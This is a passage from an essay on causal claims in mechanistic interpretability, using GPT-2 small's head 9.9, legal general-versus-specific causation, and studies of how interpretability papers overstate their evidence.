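1. The network computes with the same equations on every prompt.
2. Head 9.9's effect on the Mary prompt follows from those equations.
3. So the head has the same effect on every prompt.

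The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because the effect also depends on the values that the prompt puts into the equations. The equations for an attention head make this clear. Let *x*_*s* be the residual stream at position *s*, as the head receives it. The head scores how strongly position *d* should attend to position *s*, turns the scores into weights *A*_*ds* that add up to 1, and writes the weighted sum to position *d*:

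score(*d*, *s*) = *x*_*d*ᵀ Ω *x*_*s*
output(*d*) = Σ_*s* *A*_*ds* V *x*_*s*

The matrices Ω and V come from the weights and never change, while every *x* depends on the prompt.

Franco and colleagues use a standard decomposition that splits Ω into pairs of directions, *u*_*k* and *v*_*k*, each pair with a strength σ_*k*:

score(*d*, *s*) = Σ_*k* σ_*k* (*x*_*d* · *u*_*k*)(*v*_*k* · *x*_*s*)

A head can attend to a name because its inputs match along any one of these pairs. Suppose a head has two pairs, each of strength 3. On one prompt, both inputs have the value 1 along the first pair and 0 along the second. On another prompt, the values are swapped. The score is 3 on both prompts, and the head copies the right name each time. But an earlier component that writes only along the first pair is a cause of the attention on the first prompt and has no effect on it on the second, even though the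 weights are the same.

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a real example, because the signals that steer it depend on the order of the names. Franco and colleagues found that the signals for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads write a feature that marks it as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final position, and head 9.9 responds to the match. If a researcher patched those four heads on such a prompt and inferred from the fixed weights that they steer head 9.9 in general, the inference would be wrong for the Mary prompt, where the right name comes first.

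In mGPT, a multilingual model, the same components handle the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many of the signals between components are specific to one language. Circuits differed more between more distant languages, though the comparison covered only six pairs.

The weights do support some general claims. Whatever the prompt, head 9.9's output is a weighted sum of V*x*_*s*, so if V turns the representation of a name into a higher logit for that name, the head will raise the logit of any name it attends to strongly enough. This is a conditional claim, and it has three gaps:

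- It doesn't say when the head attends to a name, which depends on the scores.
- The representation of a name in layer 9 includes whatever the earlier layers have added on that prompt. Wang and colleagues' copying test used the representation after the first layer.
- It doesn't say whether the model's answer depends on the head, which depends on the other components that are active, including any backups.

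Reading an algorithm from the weights also usually means dropping terms that look too small to matter, but a term that is small on the prompts the researcher examined can be large on others.

Adding a condition on the prompt can repair the argument. If a researcher can state a condition *C* and show that the weights, together with *C*, are enough to produce the effect, then the effect occurs on every prompt that satisfies *C*. This works for the toy backup network because the prompt contributes only the signal *S*. Whatever holds on one prompt with *S* = 1 holds on all of them, so a single run is enough to show that the main component is a cause on every such prompt. A prompt contributes far more to a real language model. The order of the names is a partial condition for head 9.9, because it predicts which signals steer the head but doesn't determine whether the model's answer depends on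 the head.

### From an effect to a function

A claim about function needs the most, even when the researcher has measured the head's effect on a prompt exactly. On the Mary prompt, head 9.9 attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary". That fits at least three rules:

- The head raises whichever name it attends to.
- The head raises the first name in the sentence.
- The head raises "Mary".

If the head attends to "Alice" in the sentence "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", these three rules predict a higher logit for "Alice", "Bob" and "Mary" respectively. This prompt can therefore eliminate two of the rules, which makes it a better second test than another sentence in which Mary comes first. It leaves other possibilities open, such as a head that copies any word it attends to.

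Ordinary patching also leaves the head's place in the network unclear. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements in which patching a component *A* changes the output through a later component *B*. In the first, *B* passes on *A*'s signal, which has no other route to the output. In the second, *A* writes to the output directly, while *B* reads *A* and boosts or cancels the result. Patching whole components cannot distinguish the two, but path patching can, because only the second arrangement has a direct connection from *A* to the output. Calling *B* a "mover" would be correct only in the first arrangement.

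### From the general claim back to one prompt

A general causal claim doesn't establish what caused a particular output, although people often reason as if it did. Head 9.9 generally causes GPT-2 small to output the right name, but when the model outputs the right name on one prompt, another route may have produced it while head 9.9 attended to something else. A head can have an effect on average and still have none on many prompts. In the same way, smoking generally causes heart attacks, but if Harry smoked and then had a heart attack, it doesn't follow that smoking caused it.

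The inference from the general claim to this prompt becomes valid if the claim covers every prompt of a kind that includes this one. Otherwise, the general claim gives only a probability, which may change with each further fact the researcher learns about the prompt. Suppose the model is right on all 500 prompts in a test set, and head 9.9 is a but-for cause on 450 of them. For a prompt drawn at random from the set, the probability that the head is a but-for cause is 90%. Now suppose the right name comes first in 250 of the prompts, including all 50 exceptions. For a prompt where the right name comes first, like the Mary prompt, the probability is then 200 in 250, or 80%.

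Courts in the United States face this problem in toxic-tort cases, in which someone claims that a substance made them ill. According to Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, the plaintiff has to prove both general causation, that the exposure can cause the injury at all, and specific causation, that it caused this plaintiff's injury. Evidence for general causation comes from studies of groups, and it is not enough by itself. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) likewise write in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that epidemiology addresses whether an agent can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular person.

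In law, the question of general causation comes first. Rodricks (2006) explains that without convincing evidence of general causation, a plaintiff can't make a reasonably convincing case that a chemical caused their own disease, so the scientific evaluation moves on to the individual only when general causation looks established. This order makes sense because nobody can observe what would have happened to the plaintiff without the exposure, and researchers usually can't run experiments on people to find out. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) notes that, apart from clinical trials of drugs, epidemiological studies are observational for ethical reasons. Toxicologists can control the dose, but they work with animals and tissues.

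In a network, the order is reversed. A researcher can rerun the Mary prompt with head 9.9 patched and find out whether the answer depended on that head, without knowing anything about what the head usually does. In the example above, the run would replace the 80% with a yes or a no, or with a search for a witness if the answer didn't change. The general claim remains uncertain.

Law and interpretability also differ in what they mean by "general". If general causation requires only that an agent can cause the injury in someone, then one proven case establishes it, and it corresponds to "cause on some prompts". An interpretability researcher who says that a head generally moves names means much more. The legal question is difficult because nobody can prove the single case directly, even though the court needs only a weak general claim.

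### How papers word their claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues measured how often interpretability papers use wording stronger than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and scored each claim's method and language separately on Pearl's ladder, from 1 for association to 3 for counterfactuals. For methods, training a classifier on activations counted as 1 and activation patching as 2. For language, "correlates with" counted as 1, "mediates" as 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as 3. They recorded a gap when the language scored higher than the method.

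| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

One claim had no method score. There was a gap in 53.5% of the claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Papers about circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

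The annotation has several weak points, most of which the study itself reports.

- When Claude Opus 4.5, the language model that did the original scoring, scored the claims again with a fixed prompt, the share with a gap fell to 41.9%.
- Seven language models, including that one, scored the same claims for comparison. All seven agreed on the score for the language in only 34.4% of cases. Their agreement on this score was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and missed the threshold of 0.6 that the study had set in advance.
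- In a fact-check of 43 claims against the original papers, 16% needed correction.
- Hedges didn't lower the score, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".
- Without the 12 gaps that came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the share falls to 47.0%.

The study also treats the word "encodes" inconsistently, which matters because it gives the word as a typical source of gaps. Its instructions for annotators put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Under the checklist, a classifier that can decode Y from X would be enough to support the claim. The safest conclusion is that a large minority of the claims, and perhaps half, allow a stronger reading than the method supports. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

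The study's ladder ranks claims differently from the six levels above. Pearl's ladder puts questions about a single case at the top, because population data can't usually answer them. The annotators' instructions partly follow this order, since they place a patch that tests what would have happened on one given prompt on the top rung, above ordinary activation patching. But for a network, the single case is the easiest to settle. So a paper can make a claim on Pearl's highest rung that needs no further premise, and then overreach by dropping the words "on this prompt".

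*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One coder read ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two coders then checked 30 papers and also found no such section, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would be unlikely to reveal one. The ten-paper result is more informative, though those papers weren't selected at random.

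Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind patching, including that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric captures the property of interest. Not every claim needs all of these. The but-for claim about the Mary prompt is true whether or not other pathways exist. But the claim that head 9.9 performs a function in the model's normal operation requires that the patch activated no dormant pathway, because otherwise the measured effect may not be part of normal operation.

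Anthropic's 2025 papers on attribution graphs present each graph as a description of what the model computed on one prompt. A graph shows which learned features influenced which others on the way to the output. Franco and colleagues, summarising this approach, describe the graphs as "prompt-level" and point out that they come from a learned replacement model, a substitute network that is easier to trace. A properly scoped claim would be that, on this prompt and in the replacement model, these features led to the answer. Patching the original model on the same prompt can test whether the claim holds there too, but extending it beyond that prompt requires runs on other prompts.

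Franco and colleagues' method traces the original model in a single run. It finds signals whose removal from a head's input would make the head stop attending to a given word. This is a but-for claim about the head's attention on that prompt, which is narrower than the word "circuit" suggests. It doesn't by itself show that the final answer depends on those signals.

### Whether the wording matters if the method works

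One response is that researchers should worry less about the form of their claims. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version that Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025. On this pragmatic view, researchers should choose a proxy task on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge a method more by its performance on that task than by internal measures of quality. The view is a reaction to failures in which methods scored well on measures such as how accurately a set of features reconstructs the activations, but researchers learned little from the scores about what the model was doing. Its supporters can also point to practical successes. Researchers can use directions in a model's activations to make it refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve.

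Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and classifiers trained on learned features that fail when the type of text changes. On their view, researchers with a theory of what a method can identify know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

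The pragmatists seem to be right about some of the levels. Someone who wants to use a patch on the same kind of text they tested it on only needs to know that it works well on average, and a good result on a random sample of that text supports that claim. They don't have to know whether head 9.9 is "really" a name mover.

But the later claims still need their premises. Someone who relies on a method for text unlike the test set assumes that the new text responds in the same way, whether they describe the result as causal, as practical or as a success rate. Joshi and colleagues' alternative is also limited, since guarantees about what a method identifies rest on assumptions about the data, which may fail on new text just as the proxy might. The remedy in both cases is to test on the text in question, or to find a condition, such as the order of the names, that predicts where the result will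 hold.
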